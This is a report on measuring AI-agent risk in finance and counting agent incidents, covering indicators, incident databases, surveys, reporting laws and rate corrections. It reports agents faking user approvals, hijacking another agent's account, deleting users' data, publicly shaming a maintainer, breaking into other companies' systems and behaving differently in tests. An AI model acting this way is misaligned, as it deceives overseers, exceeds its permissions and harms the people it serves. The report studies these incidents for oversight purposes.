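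The existence of tools that can make payments does not mean agents are using them to pay. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that shoppers and merchants had so far used agents mainly for recommendations, with people still completing the purchase. She added that technology firms and payment companies were working to automate that last step. The number of payment tools indicated where a regulator should start asking questions well before transaction data could.

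### Four indicators for agents in finance

For the next stage, Stein proposes that financial authorities track agents' share of all transactions, the concentration of their activity in particular markets or periods, the correlation between their actions, and early signs of stress that agents have caused. He doesn't say how high any of these would have to be to become dangerous.

Agents' share of transactions depends on whether one counts payments or money. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day and agents make 50,000 of them, averaging $20, while the rest average $400. Agents then make 5% of the payments but move less than 0.3% of the money. The share of payments matters for the load on the bank's computers and fraud team, while the share of money matters for whether agents could drain the bank's cash.

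Agents can also make a small share of a day's payments but most of the payments in a particular minute. If 30,000 of the agents' payments arrive in the same minute, perhaps because wages have just come in, and people's payments are spread evenly over the day, agents account for about 98% of the payments in that minute. A bank should therefore measure agents' share of payments over short periods as well as over the day.

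The usual measure of concentration among suppliers is the combined share of the top three, but it can mislead. Three suppliers with 15%, 15% and 14% of a market have the same combined share as three with 40%, 2% and 2%, but the failure of the largest would do far more damage in the second market. Economists often square the shares and add them up, which gives 646 for the first market and 1,608 for the second, before counting the smaller suppliers.

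Early signs of stress might include a sudden jump in failed payments, a bank running short of cash at an odd hour, or a price that collapses and recovers within minutes. All of these happened before agents existed, so it is hard to tell whether agents caused a particular case. If an agent uses a customer's browser and password, the bank may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. Researchers have proposed giving agents identifiers. Without them or something similar, a bank can't reliably measure even the first indicator, the agents' share.

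### Why agents can fail together

Correlation between agents' decisions can turn a small average risk into a large occasional one. For example, 10,000 agents might manage people's savings at a bank, each with a 1% chance of withdrawing the money on any given day. If the agents decide independently, the number of withdrawals will almost always be between 70 and 130 a day, and the bank can easily keep enough cash. If they all run on one model, read the same news and react identically, there are no withdrawals on 99 days out of 100, and all 10,000 agents withdraw on the other day. The average is 100 withdrawals a day in both cases, so an indicator based on averages can't distinguish them.

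Real agents would fall somewhere in between. The usual size of the daily variation, its standard deviation, is

standard deviation = √( N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ] )

where N is the number of agents, p is each one's chance of withdrawing, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for independent agents to 1 for identical ones. With 10,000 agents and a 1% chance, the standard deviation is about 10 when ρ is 0. When ρ is only 0.01, it is about 100. A day with 300 withdrawals, practically impossible before, becomes something the bank has to plan for.

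The bank can use the same formula to look for correlation in its own records. If the daily count varies ten times as much as it would for independent agents, the agents are probably reacting to something in common. The cause could be harmless, since people also withdraw more on payday. The bank should compare agents with human customers over the same days before concluding that the model is the cause.

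Agents that share a model can behave in correlated ways because a faulty update reaches them all at once, an outage stops them all, or similar training leads them to similar conclusions from the same information. Breeden cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted many organisations at once in 2024. No AI agent was involved, but those organisations similarly depended on one supplier.

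Using different models reduces this risk but does not remove it. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI programs traded with one another. The programs could end up manipulating prices by repeatedly responding to each other's trades, even though they never communicated. Counting how many firms use each model would not have revealed this manipulation.

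### What financial authorities plan to track

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) provides the most detailed official list of indicators. The Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected some data on AI adoption, but fewer than half did so every year and none did so more often. The number of public payment servers in Stein's data doubled about every two and a half months, so an annual survey could miss several doublings.

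The Financial Stability Board suggests measuring adoption with inventories of how firms use AI, divided by activity, type of AI and importance to the business. An authority could then distinguish an agent that drafts internal notes from one that approves loans. Where such inventories are too hard to compile, the Board suggests proxies such as patents, job advertisements and research spending. These are easier to get but are poor measures of agent use, since a bank can file patents without giving an agent access to accounts.

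Proposed indicators of dependence on suppliers include the number of critical AI services that rely on one provider or a closely connected group, and the number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations depend on outside AI. Both measure the risk more directly than a count of AI users. But they require deciding which services are critical, and authorities mostly rely on firms' own judgement for this. When banks adapt a supplier's model, some report it as the supplier's and others as their own, so dependence on outside AI is also hard to count consistently.

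In UK surveys, the three most frequently named model providers accounted for 18% of firms' mentions of providers in 2022 and 44% in 2024. Because this indicator counts mentions, a bank testing a model with ten employees adds as much to the figure as one that runs its whole customer service on a model. To estimate how much activity would stop if one model failed, an authority would have to weight each mention by the activity that depends on that model.

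The Financial Stability Board has least to offer on correlation. It says that direct measures, such as stress test results or data on how AI models interact, aren't available yet. Instead, it proposes counting the institutions that use each popular model or data source, gathering information on how autonomously AI acts in important markets, and testing statistically whether prices move together more where firms use more AI. One working paper it cites used ChatGPT outages as a natural experiment and found that they coincided with changes in trading volume and price variation. The approach is clever, but it measures the effect of investors consulting a chatbot, which is quite different from agents trading.

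The Bank of England monitors four channels of risk, set out in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025): the use of AI in banks' and insurers' core decisions, AI in financial markets, failures at AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. According to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee assessed the size of the risk in each channel, its direction, and whether there was enough data to track it. The committee found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, partly because firms thought it too unpredictable for important decisions. It expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly, and asked for further work on agents in payments and markets because a firm's incentives may not account for harm to others. For example, a bank might gain from faster payment agents while some of the resulting fraud harms its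 competitors' customers.

The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms behave, survey firms every two years. Their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), shows why counting users isn't enough. As 凤凰网 reported in November, 80% of the firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. Adoption would already have crossed a threshold based on the 80%, although people still make nearly all the decisions that worry the Bank. The 2% is the better figure to watch, but about 100 firms completed the questionnaire, so it represents roughly two firms. A doubling might mean only that two more firms had changed their settings or read the question differently.

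The survey also found that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. The 2024 survey found that suppliers provided 33% of all AI uses, but because the two surveys measured different things, these figures don't show whether dependence on suppliers has increased.

The Bank has also started work on the missing measure of correlation. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Breeden (2026) described simulations of the conditions in which trading agents start to herd, meaning that they buy or sell together. In her June speech, she named Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements as partners, and said the aim was to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. A simulation can vary one feature at a time, which nobody can do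 in a live market. But agents may act differently when real money is involved, and Breeden noted that some models behave differently in tests.

In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank might run a stress test. The following month, the Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents at different institutions respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). A realistic test of that would require information on which models each firm's agents depend on and how those models behave under pressure. Firms may struggle to provide this information. In the Bank's survey, only 24% said they had a deep understanding of their suppliers' AI systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances that the systems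 were safe.

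## Finding and counting incidents

Calculating an incident rate also requires a count of incidents, and nobody has a complete one. News reports, users' posts, developers' logs, surveys of firms and legally required reports each cover part of the total, and each misses different incidents.

| Source | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| News-based databases | Unusual or dramatic cases, especially those with a victim | Technical failures, and anything a company keeps private | Days to months |
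| Users' posts | Coding agents that disobey or deceive the person running them | Confidential work, and users who don't notice or don't post | Minutes at best |
| Developers' logs | Behaviour that no user saw, and how many runs there were | Whatever nobody searches for | Hours to find at best, sometimes months to publish |
| Surveys of firms | Incidents that companies know about but don't publish | How many incidents there were, and how serious | Often a year |
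| Mandatory reports | Serious harm that fits the legal definition | Near misses and minor disobedience | 2 to 15 days under the EU's AI Act |

Suppose the medical-records agent leaves an allergy out of a summary and the doctor notices in time. The doctor can't post a screenshot because of confidentiality, no journalist hears of it, and probably no law requires anyone to report a harm that didn't happen. The near miss won't appear in any count unless the hospital records it.

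### News reports

The two best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database, which people edit, and the OECD's monitor, which uses AI to label news stories. Both depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) argues that this favours cases that are novel, emotional or deadly. For example, a recent entry in the database, number 1697, concerns a former police officer in California who used licence-plate readers to track a woman he was seeing and later pleaded guilty. No AI agent was involved. A coding agent that quietly gives itself permission to change files is much less likely to make the news.

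*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 entries added to the database from May through July 2026. That number depends partly on how fast the editors work, because a case can take months to reach the database. Anyone plotting a trend should therefore use the date of each event and treat the most recent months as incomplete.

The OECD's monitor has a different problem, because its entries aren't comparable units. It logged the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, a summary of news coverage of more than 300 incidents, as a single "AI Incident". It gave the same label to job cuts at Barclays, on the grounds that AI had made some of the bank's work more efficient and that losing a job is a harm. A count of entries would therefore give the Barclays job cuts the same weight as the more than 300 incidents combined.

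Filtering for agents doesn't solve this. The OECD monitor labelled a case of students cheating in exams with smart glasses as "high-action autonomy", its category for systems that act with no human involved, even though the students directed the cheating throughout. Anyone who wants to count agent incidents from this source has to read the entries.

AI can reduce the work of sorting reports. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight language models with expert reviewers at classifying the AI Incident Database's reports. Better classification would help with mixed categories, but it can't add incidents that no journalist covered. The 50% year-on-year rise in reported AI incidents that Booth (2026) described in *TIME* in January is poor evidence about agents, because it also depends on press coverage and includes AI of every kind.

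News-based databases are still useful for finding severe cases and the products involved. A hospital choosing a medical-records agent could search them for the product's name, but it shouldn't treat an empty result as evidence of a good safety record.

### Users' posts

Shaffer Shane and his co-authors at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for incidents the press had missed. Users often post screenshots when an agent does something alarming, and the researchers collected these from X. They were looking for *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's user or developer didn't intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, in which an AI system acts against people's intentions or conceals something, but doesn't necessarily do both. Most of what they found belongs in this wider category.

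The search had four stages.

1. The researchers collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. That left 183,420. The paper's abstract calls these "transcripts", though many were presumably jokes, complaints or pictures of something else.
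3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post, including any text in the images, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot showing behaviour that looks more like disobedience or concealment than an ordinary error. The evidence may still be partial, the behaviour minor or the source slightly doubtful. Nearly three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, so the total depends heavily on the cut-off.

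| Lowest score counted | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 698 |
| 6 | 182 |
| 7 | 30 |
| 8 | 1 |

One incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming him. Its owner later shared its instructions, which contained no request for anything like that.

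METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a much shorter list with a stricter entry requirement. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes only cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Of its 44 cases, 25 involve both overreach and deception. A hand-checked list like this is good for studying what agents do wrong, but it is too small to support a monthly trend.

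### How far to trust the 698

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and the researchers compared their scores with those of nine language models. The experts' chance-corrected agreement with each other was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against the experts' combined ratings, but this slightly overstates its performance because averaging two people's scores removes some of their individual differences and makes the target easier to match.

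The researchers also picked the 52 posts to include clear examples and clear non-examples. The real task was harder, since the model had to find fewer than 900 posts among 183,420. If it wrongly gave a 5 to one in every 1,000 irrelevant posts, about 180 of the 895 posts, or a fifth, would be errors. Having people check a random sample of a few hundred posts that scored 4, 5 or 6 would show how common such errors are.

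Duplicates could have distorted the count even more. One story, about an agent that bulk-deleted a user's emails and ignored her commands to stop, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that involved the same product and the same type of action within 60 days. This also merged unrelated events, including six cases in which Claude deleted different users' data. The researchers checked every group of three or more posts by hand and separated those six.

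They may have split another group of posts into too many incidents. They counted five posts about the coding service Replit as five incidents, but in their own notes they describe one as a later report of a database deletion already on the list, another as a follow-up to a wiped codebase, and a third as a round-up of several agents' failures. An error of two or three is small in a total of 698, but it would matter to a company counting 10 incidents a quarter. Such a company should number each event when it is first reported and attach later reports to that number.

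The posts could also be fake or exaggerated. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the model to give low scores to jokes, promotions and implausible claims, but they accept that some inauthentic reports probably got through. They compare their data to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report suspected side effects of medicines. No single report is reliable, but the regulator can use a cluster of them to decide what to investigate.

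### What the incidents were

Most of the harm was small or easy to reverse, and none of it was catastrophic. Agents mainly worked with code and data, which people can often restore from backups. In one case, Claude invented a message from its user approving a release, published the site and then claimed the user had written the message. In another, an agent that had lost access to a chat service took over a second agent's account to keep posting.

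A few cases were worse. Claude Code destroyed a live system holding two and a half years of students' work. Google's coding agent erased a user's entire drive after being asked to clear a cache. An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that.

The most harmful incidents were generally not the best evidence of scheming. An agent that erases a drive may have misread the request, and the paper acknowledges that it is often impossible to distinguish disobedience from incompetence. Some cases also rest on the reasoning a model shows before it answers, which doesn't always match how it reached the answer. These problems are serious for someone studying whether AI systems deceive people, but they matter less to the owner of the drive, for whom the erasure is an incident whatever its cause.

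That difference in purpose also limits how a company can use the figures, because they may leave out the incidents it most needs to know about. The scoring instructions require the model to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors and to give a 0 to most cases in which a person manipulated the AI. If an engineer's agent confused two names and deleted the table of live orders, the case would probably score too low to count. So would a case in which a payment agent obeyed instructions hidden in a fraudster's invoice.

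### The fivefold rise

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month of their data and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase that is too large to be chance. The number of posts that passed the first screening, a rough measure of how much people were discussing scheming, rose only 1.7-fold, and posts reacting negatively to AI rose 1.3-fold. More talk about AI therefore doesn't explain the whole increase.

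The increase could still have a harmless explanation. OpenClaw, a free program for running agents, and several new coding models came out during those five months. If many users moved from chatbots to agents, there would have been more deleted files to report even if each agent behaved as before. Users may also have learned that a screenshot gets more attention than a written complaint, which would raise the share of posts with good evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method can't separate these causes, because it doesn't record how many times an agent could have misbehaved and didn't.

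Their sample also comes only from X, where people who post about AI are often programmers or enthusiasts. Coding agents are therefore probably overrepresented, and agents in hospitals, schools and government offices underrepresented. Many professionals also can't share what happens at work. The researchers conclude that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, but they can't estimate by how much.

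### The Observatory's monthly counts

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute. News coverage of its July figures included The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) cites the Observatory's 28 August report, which counted 158 incidents in June, 306 in July and 338 in the 30 days to 7 August.

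The periods differ slightly in length, so a daily average makes them easier to compare with the original study.

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The count almost doubled between June and July, but June was unusually low compared with February and March, and July only brought the count back to about the level of those months. The early August figure was a record, but only 7% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. A regulator with the rule "investigate if incidents double in a month" would have come very close to acting in July, while one comparing July with the average of the past six months would have seen a much smaller change.

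The Observatory's running total, 1,664 incidents by 9 August, supports the same conclusion. If that total includes the original 698, the Observatory found 966 in the 150 days after the study ended, or 6.4 a day. In that case, incidents must have become much less frequent in spring before rising again in summer.

Nobody has established why. Chance isn't a good explanation for July's count, since a monthly count of around 158 would normally vary by only about 25 in either direction if the incidents were independent. OpenAI disclosed that month that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the news may have prompted users to post about incidents they would otherwise have ignored. Publishing the number of screened posts for each month, as the original paper did, would help test this.

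Some examples in the August report show that approval records can be unreliable. Agents inserted fake user messages to simulate consent, and one imitated its user's writing style in a made-up instruction to delete a folder of source code. A conversation record that an agent can write to doesn't prove that a person approved anything, so approvals need to be stored somewhere the agent can't write to.

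The Observatory's counts work best as a reason to investigate. They are available quickly and cover every developer's models. The organisation that produces them recommends more spending on this kind of monitoring, so it helps that the method is public and outsiders can check it. The counts shouldn't trigger any action automatically, because they capture far fewer incidents than occur and depend on who chooses to post.

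### Developers' logs

A developer's logs can show incidents that no user noticed. They also show how often nothing went wrong, so they can be used to calculate an incident rate, which a collection of screenshots cannot. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, for example, describes agents attacking real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs (8%) during a test in July. That rate isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because the institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and turned off some safety filters.

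The institute was also fast. Its security team noticed strange data transfers on 28 July, contained the incident within about an hour of discovery and published an account on 4 August. Developers have sometimes taken much longer. Insurance Journal (2026) reported on 3 August that Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its models at three companies, dating back to April. OpenAI widened its review beyond the Hugging Face intrusion and found earlier escapes it hadn't made public. One source described them as limited and said none of the agents appeared to have left OpenAI's network.

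According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, fuller reports from both companies later also showed that their agents had gone further in the known incidents than the first accounts suggested.

These cases are the best evidence that incidents go unreported even at the companies with the most complete records. The logs existed in April, but someone has to search a log to find an incident in it, and much of the searching began only after a scandal. The number of incidents a developer reports therefore depends on how hard it searches. A developer that reports none might have safe agents or might not have checked, so a regulator should ask how many sessions it reviewed and what it searched for.

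A burst of searching can also create a false trend. Suppose a company reviews six months of logs in July and finds 12 incidents, 10 of which happened between February and June. If it counts them by date of discovery, all 12 fall in July, which looks like a sharp rise. If it counts them by date of occurrence, July has two, the same as the monthly average for the earlier months. The company needs to keep both dates, because a long gap between them means that an agent could do damage for months before anyone stopped it.

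Outsiders see very little of this material. The leading developers have agreed to share some safety information with each other, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how they had implemented this agreement. A regulator that wants regular figures from developers' logs will probably have to require developers to report them.

### Surveys of firms

Surveys can reach incidents that companies know about but would never publish, but their results vary widely. Surveys in 2026 put the share of companies that had experienced an incident with an AI agent at about half, 65% and 88%. Sampling error can't explain that range, because a result of 65% from 500 respondents would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

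The definition of an incident can easily make such a difference. More respondents will say yes if a survey asks about "confirmed or suspected" incidents than if it asks about confirmed harm. Counting near misses would add still more, and some respondents might include an employee pasting confidential data into a chatbot, which doesn't involve an agent.

The sample matters as much, because the question is usually whether a firm has had *at least one* incident, and firms that use agents more have more chances to say yes. If every firm has the same average number of incidents a year, λ, and they happen independently, then

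share of firms with at least one incident = 1 − e^(−λ)

If firms average 0.7 incidents each, about 50% of them will have at least one. That share rises to 65% at an average of 1.05 and 88% at 2.1. So two surveys could find shares of 50% and 88% even if the agents were equally safe, because the firms in the second survey ran three times as many. A survey of security managers at large technology companies and a survey of businesses in general could easily differ by that much. Real firms vary more than the formula assumes, but the effect is the same.

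Survey results also depend on how closely the responding firms monitor their agents. A firm that keeps no logs can honestly report no incidents, while one that has just installed a monitoring system may report several. Better supervision could therefore raise a survey's incident figure.

Many surveys about agent security come from companies that sell it, which benefit commercially from reporting many incidents. Their results can still be accurate, but this interest influences whom they survey, how broadly they define an incident and which answers they publicize. To judge a figure, a reader needs to know the exact question, how the company recruited respondents and whether all of them use agents. A figure published without these details is weak evidence.

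Even good surveys that ask only whether a firm has had an incident stop being informative when incidents become common. With an average of five incidents per firm, more than 99% of firms would have had at least one, so doubling the average to ten would barely change the result. Surveys would avoid this problem by asking how many incidents a firm had, how much the worst one cost and how many agents the firm runs.

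The existing figures support a few modest conclusions. If roughly half of companies or more say they have had an incident, a firm with hundreds of agents and no recorded incidents should check whether it would notice one. Asking the same kind of firms the same question again can show change over time, at least until the share reporting incidents gets close to 100%. None of the three figures measures how likely a given agent is to cause harm, and averaging them would mix different definitions.

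### Mandatory reports

Legal reporting duties could fill some of these gaps, since a company that has to report can't choose to stay silent. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider this too slow for an emergency, when a government might need to know within hours. But it is faster than most of the alternatives and fast enough for tracking a trend.

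Such duties normally apply only to serious harm, so they leave out most of the near misses and minor disobedience that might give an early warning. If a company's agents break its rules 200 times for every time they do serious damage, a regulator that sees only the serious cases could wait years before it has enough of them to detect a change.

Reporting systems also leave gaps because they define incidents differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses lessons from nine safety-critical industries to consider how a US system might operate, but it covers only harms that AI systems cause and excludes attacks in which an outsider compromises the system. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a plan with nearly the opposite emphasis, a framework for reporting cyber incidents that involve AI. A coalition of more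 than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed that participating companies would disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of them.

If a payment agent obeyed a fraudster's hidden instructions, that would be a cyber incident but might fall outside a reporting system for harms caused by AI. A medical-records agent's failure to list an allergy would belong in the AI system but might not count as a cyber incident. Some events would appear in both the AI system and a cyber incident system, such as an agent breaking into another company without being told to. Regulators could add the two totals without counting some events twice only if reports of the same event shared a reference number.

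### Estimating what nobody reported

An organisation with two separate lists of incidents can estimate how many are on neither. Ecologists use this method to count fish: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. For incidents, the formula is

estimated total = (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) / incidents on both lists

Suppose a company's staff reported 40 incidents last quarter, and engineers who searched the logs without seeing those reports found 50. The engineers found 10 of the 40 incidents that staff had reported, or a quarter, so their 50 are probably about a quarter of the total, which would be 200. The two lists contain 80 different incidents, leaving an estimated 120 that nobody has found.

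The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other, which is rarely quite true. A deleted database is obvious to staff and easy to find in the logs, while a subtly wrong summary may appear on neither list. Such differences make the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so the company should treat 200 as a likely minimum.

Combining public sources would raise the same problem. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the AI Incident Database, which suggests that the total is far larger than either collection. But some incidents reach the press because they first spread on X, as happened when Replit's agent deleted a database. This makes an incident on one list more likely to be on the other, so the formula would again give too low a total.

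## Turning incident counts into rates

An incident rate is only as accurate as the incident count in its numerator. Abraham and colleagues propose correcting the count for reporting delay, growth in use and media attention before inferring a trend from it.

### Three corrections

Suppose a regulator collects news reports of agents paying the wrong person and finds 40 incidents in the first quarter and 60 in the second.

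The second-quarter count is probably still incomplete. To correct for this, Abraham and colleagues measure how long past incidents took to appear, estimate what share of the recent ones should have appeared by now, and scale up the recent counts. If that share is 75%, the count rises from 60 incidents to 80.

Next, the regulator divides the incident count by exposure, which here is the number of payments agents made. If agents made 10 million payments in the first quarter and 25 million in the second, the rate fell from 4.0 to 3.2 incidents per million payments.

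The last correction is for public attention. Abraham and colleagues use the volume of Google searches on a topic to estimate how much reported incidents rise with public interest, then remove that increase. If an incident was 25% more likely to make the news in the second quarter, the 3.2 falls to about 2.6.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 40 | 60 | up 50% |
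| After correcting for delay | 40 | 80 | doubled |
| Per million payments | 4.0 | 3.2 | down 20% |
| After correcting for attention | 4.0 | 2.6 | down 36% |

Each correction adds its own error. The delay correction is least reliable for the newest month. If only a fifth of that month's reports have arrived, one extra report adds five incidents to the estimate. Delays also vary widely. For self-driving cars the average was 170 days, but the paper's fitted model implies a median of about 17, so a correction has to use the full distribution of delays, not just the average.

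Attention is the hardest to correct for because a serious incident itself makes people search, so removing everything that rises with searches can remove part of a real increase. A simpler check is to measure incidents as a share of all AI news. According to the OECD monitor, this share has fallen even though incidents seem to get more coverage. But the share would also fall if newspapers printed more stories about AI companies' profits.

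### Six phases

Abraham and colleagues then use the corrected rate to place each type of incident in one of six phases. The idea comes from public health, where agencies had to choose a response to COVID-19 long before they had reliable case numbers.

| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have gone unseen |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate |
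| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist yet |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level, and controls haven't reduced it |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe |
| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work |

A type of incident can return to an earlier phase, for example if a control stops working. Under the paper's proposal, regulators would only monitor incidents during the first two phases, but would investigate immediately during rapid expansion or when a harm is endemic and unmitigated.

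The rules that assign the phases are cruder than these definitions. They depend only on how far a month's incidents are above or below the series' average and whether incidents have risen over three months. They can't show whether anyone has introduced a control or whether the average is itself alarming.

The rules also work badly when incidents are scarce. The self-driving series averages 0.6 incidents a month, so a month with a single incident is about 0.4 standard deviations above average. Rounding the cut-off for "endemic and unmitigated" up from just below 0.5 standard deviations to 0.5 reduced the share of months in that phase from 30% to 10%, which would have changed the response of a regulator following the labels.

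### The test on self-driving cars

California is one of the few places where anyone can check such a method, because companies there must report self-driving collisions within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies on press coverage. The database held 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with at most four in any month. The state received up to 22 collision reports a month.

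The press record was a very poor guide to the official one. The correlation between their monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step. Allowing for a two-month press delay raised it only to 0.199, which chance could still explain. The paper also sorted 85 months into phases twice, once from each record. The results matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, which gives a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of only 0.062.

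Some of this failure was inevitable, because the press database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which puts those months in a phase that the official record never entered. But even in the other 39 months, the two records matched only 13 times. The records also differ in scope, since the press database includes incidents outside California and incidents involving Teslas that a human driver was supposed to be supervising.

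Press coverage can make incidents appear to rise when they are falling. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions in California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but incidents in the press record rose over the following months because coverage surged. Abraham and colleagues had not corrected for attention in this case because they considered press surges about self-driving cars to be short.

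The paper then divides the press incidents by mileage. From December 2020 to November 2024, there were 39 incidents over 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over four years. That would be a large improvement if it were real, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had never changed, chance would still produce a trend at least this steep about 27% of the time. The paper concludes that growing deployment, not growing risk, accounts for the incidents. The data are consistent with that conclusion, but they don't establish that the cars became safer.

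### Would experts do better?

Because the statistics failed, Abraham and colleagues recommend that a panel of experts on the technology decide the phase, with incident data as one input. This is sensible in principle, because an expert would have known that Cruise's cars were no longer on the roads and wouldn't have mistaken a burst of news for rising danger.

Abraham and colleagues' demonstration doesn't show that the method works. They read the press reports themselves, without convening a panel, and picked out three turning points: the first reported Waymo incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. They report that two of these match important changes in the official record. But they had already analysed that record, so they could have known which events to look for.

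The paper also assumes that no company makes its cars less safe, so only mileage can change the number of incidents. A regulator would convene a panel precisely to find out whether that assumption is true. The paper acknowledges that its reasoning identified changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

A fair test would give several experts the press reports up to a given month, hide the official record, and ask each expert separately to name the phase. Repeating the test for future months would keep the experts from benefiting from hindsight. If their agreement with the official record were far above 0.062, regulators would have a good reason to rely on panels. A panel is a reasonable way to discuss doubtful data, but until someone runs this test, nobody knows how often it would be right.

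### What growth in use could explain

Agents have no equivalent of California's mileage records. The incident count by Shaffer Shane and colleagues rose 4.9-fold between the month to 12 November 2025 and the month to 12 March 2026. The incident rate was flat if agents also did 4.9 times as much work, but rose about 2.5-fold if they did twice as much.

Nobody has published the growth in agent activity over those four months. Three available figures cover longer periods, and assuming steady growth gives a rough four-month rate from each. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites 300 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2025 and about 850 million that December. The other two figures are McKinsey's estimate of the share of large organisations scaling up agents, which rose from 27% to 40% in a year, and Stein's download counts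 for agent tools.

| Possible denominator | Growth over four months | What it would imply for the incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Large organisations scaling up agents | 1.14-fold | up 4.3-fold |
| Weekly ChatGPT users | 1.46-fold | up 3.4-fold |
| Downloads of agent tools | 4.9-fold | no change |

The exact match in the last row is a coincidence. Downloads grew about 175-fold in 13 months, but they count installations, and nobody knows whether tool calls grew as fast. The other two figures are probably too low, because most ChatGPT users were chatting rather than running agents, and an organisation that multiplies its agents tenfold still counts as one organisation.

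If developers published the number of sessions in each product every month, anyone could divide the number of incidents involving Claude Code by its number of sessions, and do the same for its competitors.

Correcting for attention is easier. Dividing the growth in incidents by the 1.7-fold growth in screened posts leaves a 2.9-fold rise in incidents per post. This may correct too much, because real incidents also generate posts. It also doesn't account for how much people used agents, so the 2.9-fold rise isn't a rise in incidents per session.

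### How much of a change could be chance

The Loss of Control Observatory found 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, a ratio of 1.94. Even if nothing had changed, the two months would have differed somewhat by chance. For two counts a and b of independent incidents, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio is

b/a × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

With counts of 158 and 306, the interval for their ratio runs from about 1.6 to 2.35. That is well above 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the rise.

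But the interval accounts only for chance, and the count can also change because people use agents more or less. Weekly users of OpenAI's coding and work agents roughly quadrupled between early June and late August, though the two figures may not cover the same products. If that growth was steady, the number of users rose about 1.7-fold a month, which is inside the interval, so July's agents may have been no more likely to misbehave than June's.

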